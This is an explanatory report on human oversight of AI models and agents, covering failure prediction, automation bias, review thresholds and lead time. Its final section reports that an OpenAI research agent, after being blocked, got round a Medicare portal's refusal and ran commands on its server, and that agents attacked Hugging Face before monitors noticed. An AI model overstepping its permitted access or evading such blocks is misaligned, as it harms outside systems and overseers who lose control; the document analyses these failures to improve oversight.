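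In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models act as agents that search the web to answer difficult questions, and asked them to state their confidence at every step. The confidence stated at the end of a run separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded an AUROC of 0.60, and even at 90% of the way all were below 0.70.

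One likely reason is that agents often abandon one line of search for another. On one set of questions, this happened in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. In one example, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 85% when the fourth, which combined the clues, led it to the right man. Stopping the agent when its confidence was lowest would have prevented it from reaching the correct answer. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final confidence score and restarting the task if that score is low.

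Research on predicting failure early in an agent's run seems more promising. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that probes of a model's internal activations can predict failure from the first round of interaction. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) finds that simple features of an agent's first use of a tool, such as how many words the question shares with the retrieved page, help predict later failure. Some runs in that study contained feedback the researchers had corrupted, so the features may partly have detected the corruption.

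Such results are hard to interpret because a predictor can do well just by recognising hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every run using only its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 within each task, which is no better than chance.

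They then analysed large collections of repeated attempts. The table gives AUROCs for 80,036 runs by three older models on programming tasks. A turn is one step by the agent. The last column compares only runs by the same model on the same task.

| What the predictor used | All runs together | Runs on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
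| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the failure rate of the model on that task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In 67,074 other runs by a stronger model, the AUROC within a task stayed at about 0.50 even after 20 turns. Among 17 models in a third collection, the AUROC ranged from 0.83 for the weakest to below 0.50 for the two strongest. This is only an association, but if it holds for newer models, their early failures will be even harder to recognise.

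Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also probed internal activations in two open models and got an average AUROC of 0.51 within a task. They suggest that early predictions from activations may reflect the task's difficulty. They didn't test this in the environments Ruan and colleagues used, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Both results could be right, since abandoning tasks that are too hard also saves computing time.

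*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) addresses a related problem in training monitors. If every step of a failed run counts as an example of failure, the monitor also learns from the early steps, before anything had gone wrong. The paper instead counts steps as part of the failure only from the first serious error that the agent never corrected.

In simulations based on recorded runs, stopping agents early increased the number of tasks solved within a fixed budget only when the monitor's AUROC on runs of the same task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. A lower AUROC is enough if an alarm only prompts an overseer to look at the run, because a false alarm then takes a few minutes of her time instead of ending a run that would have succeeded. But picking runs of the same task at random would work almost as well as using such monitors.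 She would gain more from knowing which tasks the agent usually fails and from checking its results when it finishes.

### Signs that mislead

A sign misleads people when they rely on it much more than its accuracy justifies. Fluency is the most familiar example. Good grammar and a confident tone used to take some effort and knowledge, so readers could infer something about the writer from them, but a language model can write a wrong summary as fluently as a right one.

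Length misleads in a similar way. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, though these answers were no more accurate. They also tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers with the models' usual explanations. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people's judgments improved. It was then reasonable to rely on the wording, since it gave some indication of whether an answer was correct.

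The length of an agent's run can mislead too. Across many tasks, the number of turns and the amount of text so far predicted failure better than probes of the model's activations. But between runs by the same model on the same task, they had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also cite a study of 9,374 runs in which failed runs were longer than successful runs by the same agent, but often shorter than successful runs by other agents on the same task. A manager who has learned that tasks with long runs fail more often may therefore be wrong to expect a particular run to fail because it is long.

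An explanation can be persuasive without being correct. Suppose the model writes that the customer "asks for £1,200 in the second paragraph to repair her roof", when the figure in that paragraph is £7,200. The detail makes the wrong amount more convincing, but also easier to check. The explanation helps a handler who checks it against the claim, but one who treats the detail itself as evidence would be better off without it.

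A passed test is good evidence only if wrong outputs usually fail that test. Suppose 300 of 10,000 summaries are wrong, and a program checks that every summary contains a name, a date and an amount. All the correct summaries pass, but so do 270 of the wrong ones, so 2.7% of the summaries that pass are wrong, compared with 3% before the test. The cover-form check is much more informative, since only 1% of the summaries it passes are wrong. Silent defects are errors that pass every check people run, so adding more tests of the same kind won't reveal them.

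For the same reason, the number of checks in an agent's log is weak evidence that its work is correct. In 28% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent spent most of the time after the point of no return on checks that could no longer change the result. An overseer should ask whether each check would have failed if the work had been wrong. For example, if the agent that built a website in the wrong folder had tested whether its pages opened, the test might well have passed.

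### What written reasoning can show

The reasoning that many models write out can contain signs of error that the final answer lacks. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent tried to use sudo, a program that lets a user act with an administrator's rights, and an error message showed that the program was not installed. The agent wrote that it didn't seem to have the necessary rights, and then built the shared folder in the wrong place. The final report showed a folder with the correct settings, but somebody who read the reasoning could have spotted the false assumption about rights at the second step.

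The overseer can also compare what an agent writes with what it does next. Mismatches between reasoning and action made up 13.2% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues labelled. If an agent writes that it will test the new addresses on one customer first, but its next command changes the addresses of all 400, the overseer has a reason to stop it.

Reasoning without any such sign is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. The model may not write down everything that influenced its answer, and a reader can't find a mistaken assumption that was never written down. The usefulness of written reasoning can also change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning it is harder to tell from the text what the model is doing. If the insurer relies on written reasoning to catch errors, it should measure the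 hit rate on known errors again whenever it changes models.

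## Whether people notice the signs

The cover-form program flags 210 of the insurer's 300 wrong summaries, but a handler still has to see the flag, understand what it means and hold the claim to stop a payment. Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for monitoring an AI system successfully. The overseer must have access to the relevant signs, detect them and interpret them correctly.

Suppose a customer enters £7,200 on the cover form and the summary gives £1,200. If the program writes its flag to a log that handlers never open, the sign isn't available to them. If the flag is a small grey mark among twenty others, a handler may not detect it. If she sees it but assumes that the customer filled in the form wrongly, she has misinterpreted it. If 90% of flags reach the screen, and the handler notices 70% of those and correctly interprets 80% of the ones she notices, she draws the right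 conclusion from only about half of all flags (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8). The insurer would gain most here from making the flags easier to see.

### Sensitivity and reluctance to object

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. In signal detection theory, each summary gives the handler some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong summaries give more evidence on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap, so she needs a threshold above which she objects. Her sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the two groups are for her:

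d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%. A handler who objects to 80% of wrong summaries and 10% of right ones therefore has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. If the evidence in both groups follows bell curves of equal width, that d′ corresponds to an AUROC of 0.93.

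A separate number, the criterion, measures how reluctant she is to object:

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Suppose the insurer tests three handlers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, on summaries with known errors. A criterion of 0 is neutral, and a higher one means the handler needs more evidence.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 50% | 1.7% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
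| Cleo | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Ben and Cleo each catch half the errors but need different help, which a manager who looks only at hit rates might miss. Ben can tell wrong summaries from right ones as well as Ana can, but he objects only when he is nearly sure, perhaps because he has a daily quota to meet. (Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.) If the insurer persuaded him that false alarms were acceptable, he could match Ana's results. At her present sensitivity, Cleo would have to object to a third of the correct summaries to catch 80% of the errors, so she needs training or better signs.

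### Programmers and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people notice silent defects. Thirty-six people, most with intermediate programming skills, used an AI coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

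One participant didn't do the last silent-defect task, which left 71 such tasks. Participants resolved 28 of the defects, or 39%.

| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| The participant did only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
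| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The participant resolved the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. One task was to add up members' charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants had to think of that test themselves or spot the mistake by reading the code. When they had evidence of a defect, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases.

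Participants seldom realized they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, and their average confidence on those tasks was almost as high as on the tasks where they resolved it. Time was a better guide. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference may be the time it takes to fix a defect. Heart rate and eye movements did not reliably distinguish missed defects from resolved ones.

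People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also informative, but only compared with their own usual rating. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught. So a manager could learn something from a handler who says she checked a claim less carefully than usual, but little from comparing her ratings with a colleague's.

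A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The groups had only 12 and six people, respectively. Assuming the tasks were independent, the 95% intervals are 31% to 69% and 2% to 38%. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but they call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

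After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checks no more often than before, but the checks were better aimed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Their confidence did not become more accurate. Skill probably mattered too, since the seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects and the six beginners 17%. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

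The experiment reports hit rates but not false-alarm rates, so it can't show how well participants distinguished defects from correct code (d′). The tasks were also short, and the researchers had planted the defects. A defect in a large program may be harder to find, but the program's author may also know the code well enough to guess correctly what is wrong.

### Accepting wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that aviation researchers first described automation bias, in which people accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. A claims handler makes an error of commission if she pays £1,200 because the summary gives that figure, even though the customer's letter claiming £7,200 is open beside it. She makes an error of omission if she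 misses an expired policy because the system raised no alert.

A review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) distinguished this bias from complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system they rely on. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that they explained both by how people divide their attention. On this account, a handler with other work to do will check a system less often if it is usually right. That may be a sensible use of her time, but she will miss some of its errors.

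The effect can be large even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions attributed to a new AI product that did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%. A real product that made so many errors might soon lose its users' trust.

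Human advice can mislead people too. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and others (2021), people had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. Telling handlers that a summary comes from a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them on its own.

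### Physicians given wrong advice by language models

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

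Physicians given correct advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given wrong advice on three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 20. If the whole loss came from those three cases, scores on them fell by an average of 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI advice, so this gap could reflect harm from wrong advice, help from correct advice, or both. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

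In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They adopted the AI's answer in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, but they also gave up the correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

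*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Across 560 estimates, AI advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgments and overturn 38 right ones. The paper's 7% rate of automation bias (38 ÷ 560) isn't directly comparable to the 35% among Chanda's physicians, because the 560 include many cases in which the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it. Calculated the same way, the rate for Chanda's physicians would be 17 out of 736, or 2%. Under time pressure, the pathologists gave in to wrong advice no more often, but when they did, their estimates were farther off.

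### Declining vigilance and rare errors

Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for occasional signals over a long period. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer for two hours and report when it occasionally moved twice its usual distance. They missed more of these movements after the first half hour. Gaube and colleagues note that overseeing AI often involves this kind of prolonged, passive watching, to which people are poorly suited.

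People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, people searched images for a target, such as a weapon or a tumour, that appeared in about half the images in one condition and at most 30% in the other. Earlier experiments found that rarity alone could raise the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

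When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Like Ben, they could still tell targets from other things but needed more evidence before reporting one. Professional searchers showed much the same shift as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies found larger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Some experiments found only a modest drop in detection. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, people found 48% of the more common targets and 44% of the rare ones.

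Some of this reluctance is reasonable. Suppose Ana, whose d′ is 2.1, wants to make as few wrong judgments as possible, counting missed errors and false alarms equally. If half of all summaries were wrong, she would catch 86% of the errors at her best threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 14%. At the insurer's error rate of 3%, she would catch only 28% at her best threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 0.35%. Lowering the threshold further would add more false alarms than caught errors, because so many of the summaries are correct.

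The insurer probably considers a missed error much worse than a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, Ana's best threshold catches 69% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Handlers can't work out the best threshold if nobody has told them how bad each mistake is, or if their manager complains only about delays.

Feedback can increase the reluctance. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every image whether they were right was associated with an additional shift of about one standard deviation, though the 95% interval was wide (0.1 to 1.9). When errors are rare, most of this feedback confirms that people were right not to object. A handler still needs feedback to learn what errors look like, so the insurer might collect examples of missed errors for her instead of confirming every routine approval.

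These experiments used images, mostly with a single kind of target. Checking a summary against a letter is a different task, and the size of the effect there is unknown.

### Displayed confidence and highlighted passages

One way to direct users' attention is to show them how likely each output is to be right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The trial used six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

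The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it's unclear which one helped. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and the three models may recognise these more easily than mistakes they share with ChatGPT. A green light could make a shared mistake more persuasive. Earlier research is less encouraging. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of confidence scores and of training overseers as inconsistent.

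Highlighting shows a handler where to look. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched for a letter T among Ls, with boxes that supposedly came from an AI model marking possible targets. The boxes substantially improved detection even when they were right only half the time. But highlighting can also draw attention away from everything else. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites an experiment in which incorrect computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had found without help.

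Whether highlighting helps overall depends on what share of errors it covers. Suppose a handler catches 50% of errors unaided. With highlighting, she catches 90% of errors in highlighted passages and 20% of the rest. If the program highlights 80% of the errors, she catches 76% in total (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2). If it highlights only 30%, she catches 41%, which is less than the 50% she catches unaided. An insurer whose program highlights amounts should therefore test whether its handlers still notice missing dates.

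### Explanations and cited sources

Explanations can make people rely more or less on an AI's wrong outputs. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing each effect, with reliance falling when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. A page reference to the amount in a customer's letter meets that condition, but a long argument about why a claim seems genuine probably doesn't. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained nontrivial mistakes.

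In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians judged whether each cited source supported the AI's answer. This was a useful sign, since the AI was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians saw support in at least one source, and on 66% of the others. But the sign misled them when the AI was wrong.

| | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
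| AI right, physician wrong: adopted the AI's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| AI wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't vary the sources at random, so a physician who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to think the sources supported it. Even so, the table shows why an insurer shouldn't judge citations only by whether they raise average accuracy, since citations could do that and still make the remaining errors harder to stop.

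### Deciding before seeing the output

A handler who writes down the amount before she sees the summary can't adopt the model's figure without noticing that hers was different. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since Chanda's physicians had all recorded their own answers first and still gave up 35% of their correct ones when the AI disagreed. No group in that study saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show how much worse that would have been.

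The order in which the AI and the person give their opinions may also matter less than whether the person has the AI's opinion at all. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which physicians diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Physicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

Deciding first also takes time. If a handler needs six minutes to read a claim and one minute to check a summary, deciding first on all 10,000 claims takes her at least 1,000 hours instead of 167, and the summaries save her almost no time. The insurer could apply the rule only to the amount, or only to handwritten claims.

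### Planted errors

Several attempts to make people search more thoroughly for rare targets have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list some, including a forced delay before answering and a display of the areas a person hasn't yet looked at. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target removed the effect of rarity, but it meant they picked an item in every image. When they then had to decide whether that item was really a target, the effect returned.

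Becker and colleagues instead added images with known targets and told people after each one whether they had found the target. Airports already do something similar by projecting pictures of weapons into X-rays of luggage. In an experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that students inspected about as many items as before, but looked earlier at those resembling the targets planted most often.

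This benefit was limited to the kinds of targets the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. If an insurer plants only wrong amounts, its handlers probably won't get better at noticing missing dates.

Planting errors also slowed the work. In two of the experiments, students took 6% to 8% longer to decide that an image contained no target, though in the eye-tracking experiment they did not. The planted images also increased the number they had to search by a fifth or more. The insurer would also need a safeguard so that it never pays a claim based on a planted error that a handler missed.

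By planting errors, the insurer can measure its handlers' hit rates, the share of errors they catch. It can't measure this from ordinary work because nobody knows about the errors that everyone missed. If a handler catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for her hit rate on errors of that kind is 50% to 69%.

### Second reviewers

A second reviewer may catch what the first one missed. Becker and colleagues report that one study found two searchers overcome the tendency to miss rare targets, while another found that they don't. They add that employing two people for every search may be too expensive.

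A second reviewer also helps least with the errors that almost everyone misses. If each programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had an independent 39% chance of resolving any silent defect, two working separately would resolve 63%. But the chance varied by defect, and with the actual rates for the six tasks, two programmers would resolve 59% on average. For the hardest defect, which wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, a second programmer would raise the rate from 8% to only 16%.

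False alarms accumulate as well. If Ana and a colleague each object to 10% of correct summaries, and the insurer investigates whenever either of them objects, the false-alarm rate could reach 19%. Investigating only when both object reduces false alarms, but two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would then both catch only 64% of them.

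## Deciding which outputs to check before they cause harm

An insurer that can't check every claim summary its AI model writes has to choose which ones its handlers compare with the original claims. It knows the model's error rates on typed and handwritten claims, and it can look for signs of error in each summary. By using both, it can estimate how likely a particular summary is to be wrong more accurately than by using either alone.

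### Combining the error rate with a sign

Suppose the insurer runs the model twice on every claim and flags the summary if the two amounts differ. The flag has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, on typed and handwritten claims alike. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the error rate. It is simplest with odds, the chance that a summary is wrong divided by the chance that it is right:

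odds after the sign = odds before the sign × P(sign | wrong) ÷ P(sign | right)

A flag multiplies the odds of error by 6 (60% ÷ 10%), and the absence of a flag multiplies them by 0.44 (40% ÷ 90%). A handwritten claim starts with odds of 120 to 880, or 0.136. A flag raises those odds to 0.82, which is a 45% chance of error.

| | Claims | Wrong | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, handwritten | 160 | 72 | 45% |
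| Flagged, typed | 990 | 108 | 10.9% |
| Unflagged, handwritten | 840 | 48 | 5.7% |
| Unflagged, typed | 8,010 | 72 | 0.9% |

If handlers check the 1,150 flagged claims, they see 180 of the 300 wrong summaries. If they check all 1,000 handwritten claims instead, they see only 120. If they have time for 1,000 checks, they should check the 160 flagged handwritten claims and 840 of the flagged typed ones. Together, those claims contain about 164 wrong summaries.

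A handler can look at a wrong summary and still approve it. Suppose handlers catch only 40% of the errors they see, about the rate at which programmers resolved silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. If they check the flagged claims, they would stop 72 errors, and 228 would get through. If they check all 10,000 claims, they would stop only 120. If the insurer could help them catch 60% of the errors they see, they would stop 108 by checking the flagged claims alone, with little more than a tenth of the work of checking every claim.

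The table is also based on the assumption that the flag works equally well on both kinds of claim. If the model misreads a handwritten 7 the same way every time, two runs will agree and the flag will miss the error. If the hit rate were only 20% on handwritten claims, an unflagged one would have a 10.8% chance of error, almost the same as a flagged typed claim. The insurer should therefore measure the flag's hit rate separately for each kind of claim.

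Reviewers can combine several signs by multiplying the odds of error once for each. The cover-form check has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a flag from it multiplies the odds by 14. A typed claim with both flags would have a 63% chance of error. But this calculation is correct only if the two signs are independent among wrong summaries and among right ones. If an untidy layout tends to trigger both flags, the second raises the odds by less than the calculated amount.

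### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a summary is wrong, h the reviewer's hit rate, L the average loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of a check. Checking one summary prevents an expected loss of p × h × L, so the check is worth making if

p > c ÷ (h × L)

Suppose a check takes six minutes and costs £4, an error that gets through costs £200, and a check catches 40% of errors. Checking a pile then saves money if more than 4 ÷ (0.4 × 200), or 5%, of its claims contain an error. The insurer should check every pile except the unflagged typed claims.

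| | Cost of checking | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, handwritten | £640 | £5,760 | £5,120 |
| Flagged, typed | £3,960 | £8,640 | £4,680 |
| Unflagged, handwritten | £3,360 | £3,840 | £480 |
| Unflagged, typed | £32,040 | £5,760 | −£26,280 |

If the hit rate falls to 30%, the threshold rises to 6.7% and the unflagged handwritten claims are no longer worth checking. When reviewers catch fewer errors, each check prevents less harm, so fewer checks are worth their cost. A manager who responds to missed errors by ordering more checks may therefore be wasting money that would be better spent on training or tools. Hit rates also tend to fall when errors are rare, so the last row probably overstates how much harm checking the unflagged typed claims would prevent.

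The threshold for checking a claim depends on how much an error would cost. An unflagged typed claim is worth checking if that cost is more than about £1,100, so the insurer could send claims for large sums to a handler whether or not they are flagged. The cost should include the customer's loss, because an insurer that counts only its own money would treat an underpayment as a saving.

Reviewers can also do damage by changing a summary that was right. If a reviewer wrongly changes a share f of the correct summaries she checks, at a cost of W each, the threshold becomes

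p > (c + f × W) ÷ (h × L + f × W)

With f at 1% and W at £200, it rises from 5% to 7.3%, which again rules out the unflagged handwritten claims.

This threshold is based on the costs, unlike one chosen to release a fixed share of answers, as in selective answering. If handlers don't have time to check every claim above the threshold, they should start with those where each minute of checking prevents the largest loss.

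### Why some unflagged outputs need checking

If handlers read only flagged claims, they never see the 120 errors in the other 8,850. Their records would then contain only the errors the flag caught, so its hit rate would look like 100%. To find out what the flag misses, the insurer has to check a random sample of unflagged claims.

Suppose two people carefully check 500 randomly chosen unflagged claims against the originals and find 7 errors, or 1.4%. The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 2.9%, so the unflagged claims probably contain between 60 and 250 errors. If they check the flagged claims just as carefully and find 180 errors, the flag catches between about 42% and 75% of all the errors.

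At £4 per reading, this audit costs £4,000 and finds errors worth £1,400. The checking threshold would rule it out, but the threshold is based only on the loss prevented on the claim being checked. An audit also shows whether the error rates the threshold relies on are still correct.

Random checks can reveal a weak region that no sign points to. For example, a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 claims would include about 25 of the 500 invoices from the garage with the dishonest new owner. An investigator who followed up those 25 would soon find the fraud. A sample of this size can still miss very rare problems.

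### Lead time

A sign helps prevent harm only if somebody can act on it soon enough. Lead time is the interval between a sign and irreversible harm. A person can review an output after the system has acted on it only if

lead time > time to notice the sign + time to decide + time to stop or reverse the action

Suppose the program flags a summary at 10 a.m. and the insurer sends the payment at 5 p.m. If the bank can't recall the payment, the lead time is seven hours, and a handler who reads the flag the next morning is too late to stop a wrong payment. The insurer can have handlers read flags sooner or hold every flagged payment until someone has reviewed it. But 970 of the 1,150 flagged claims have correct summaries, and holding payments would make those customers wait for their money.

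Sometimes the first sign of a failure appears after the harm. In the failed agent runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the first visible sign typically came when it was too late to recover, and reading the log faster wouldn't have saved such runs. If the harm would be serious, a person or a program has to approve the action before the agent takes it.

Few of an agent's actions need approval beforehand. An agent can read a public web page without asking, because nothing has to be undone afterwards, but it needs approval to send money, delete the only copy of a file or run commands on somebody else's computer. If an agent asks permission for everything, its user may begin to approve requests without reading them. One compromise is to interrupt only suspicious runs. IT Brief New Zealand describes monitoring tools from OpenAI that can pause a long session so the user can review what happened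 and decide whether the model should continue.

### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then turned to the Medicare portal.

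| Event | Date in eastern Australia | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 29 days |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 36 hours |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days |
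| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 4 days |

An OpenAI agent that hacked a Medicare web portal did little damage. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. But nobody could undo the copying, and OpenAI recorded it only 54 days later, after finding it in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.

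Before the breach, the website had been blocking the agent, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. A refusal alone, like an error message, is weak evidence of trouble, but a refusal followed by an attempt to get round it is much stronger evidence. In this case the agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without a password. OpenAI could have prevented this by requiring approval before an agent ran commands on an outside server, but not by reviewing the log afterwards.

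The delay also left the vulnerability open to anyone else who found it. In *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes an estimate by Australia's cyber security minister that AI has cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, checking an inbox once a day is too slow for such warnings.

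A similar delay occurred when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the peak of the attack between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports his claim that this monitoring allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) adds that staff can now stop training when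 a model misuses its internet access. These are the company's own accounts, and one quick notification doesn't show what share of such cases the alarm catches.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Albanese said that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government published the recommendations without the review's findings, so it is unclear why its systems missed the breach.

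A reporting duty could have shortened only part of the 83 days between the breach and the email. OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach after 54 days, and a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A strict deadline might have saved the remaining 29 days, but shortening the first 54 would have required better monitoring.

### Recording weak regions and acting on them

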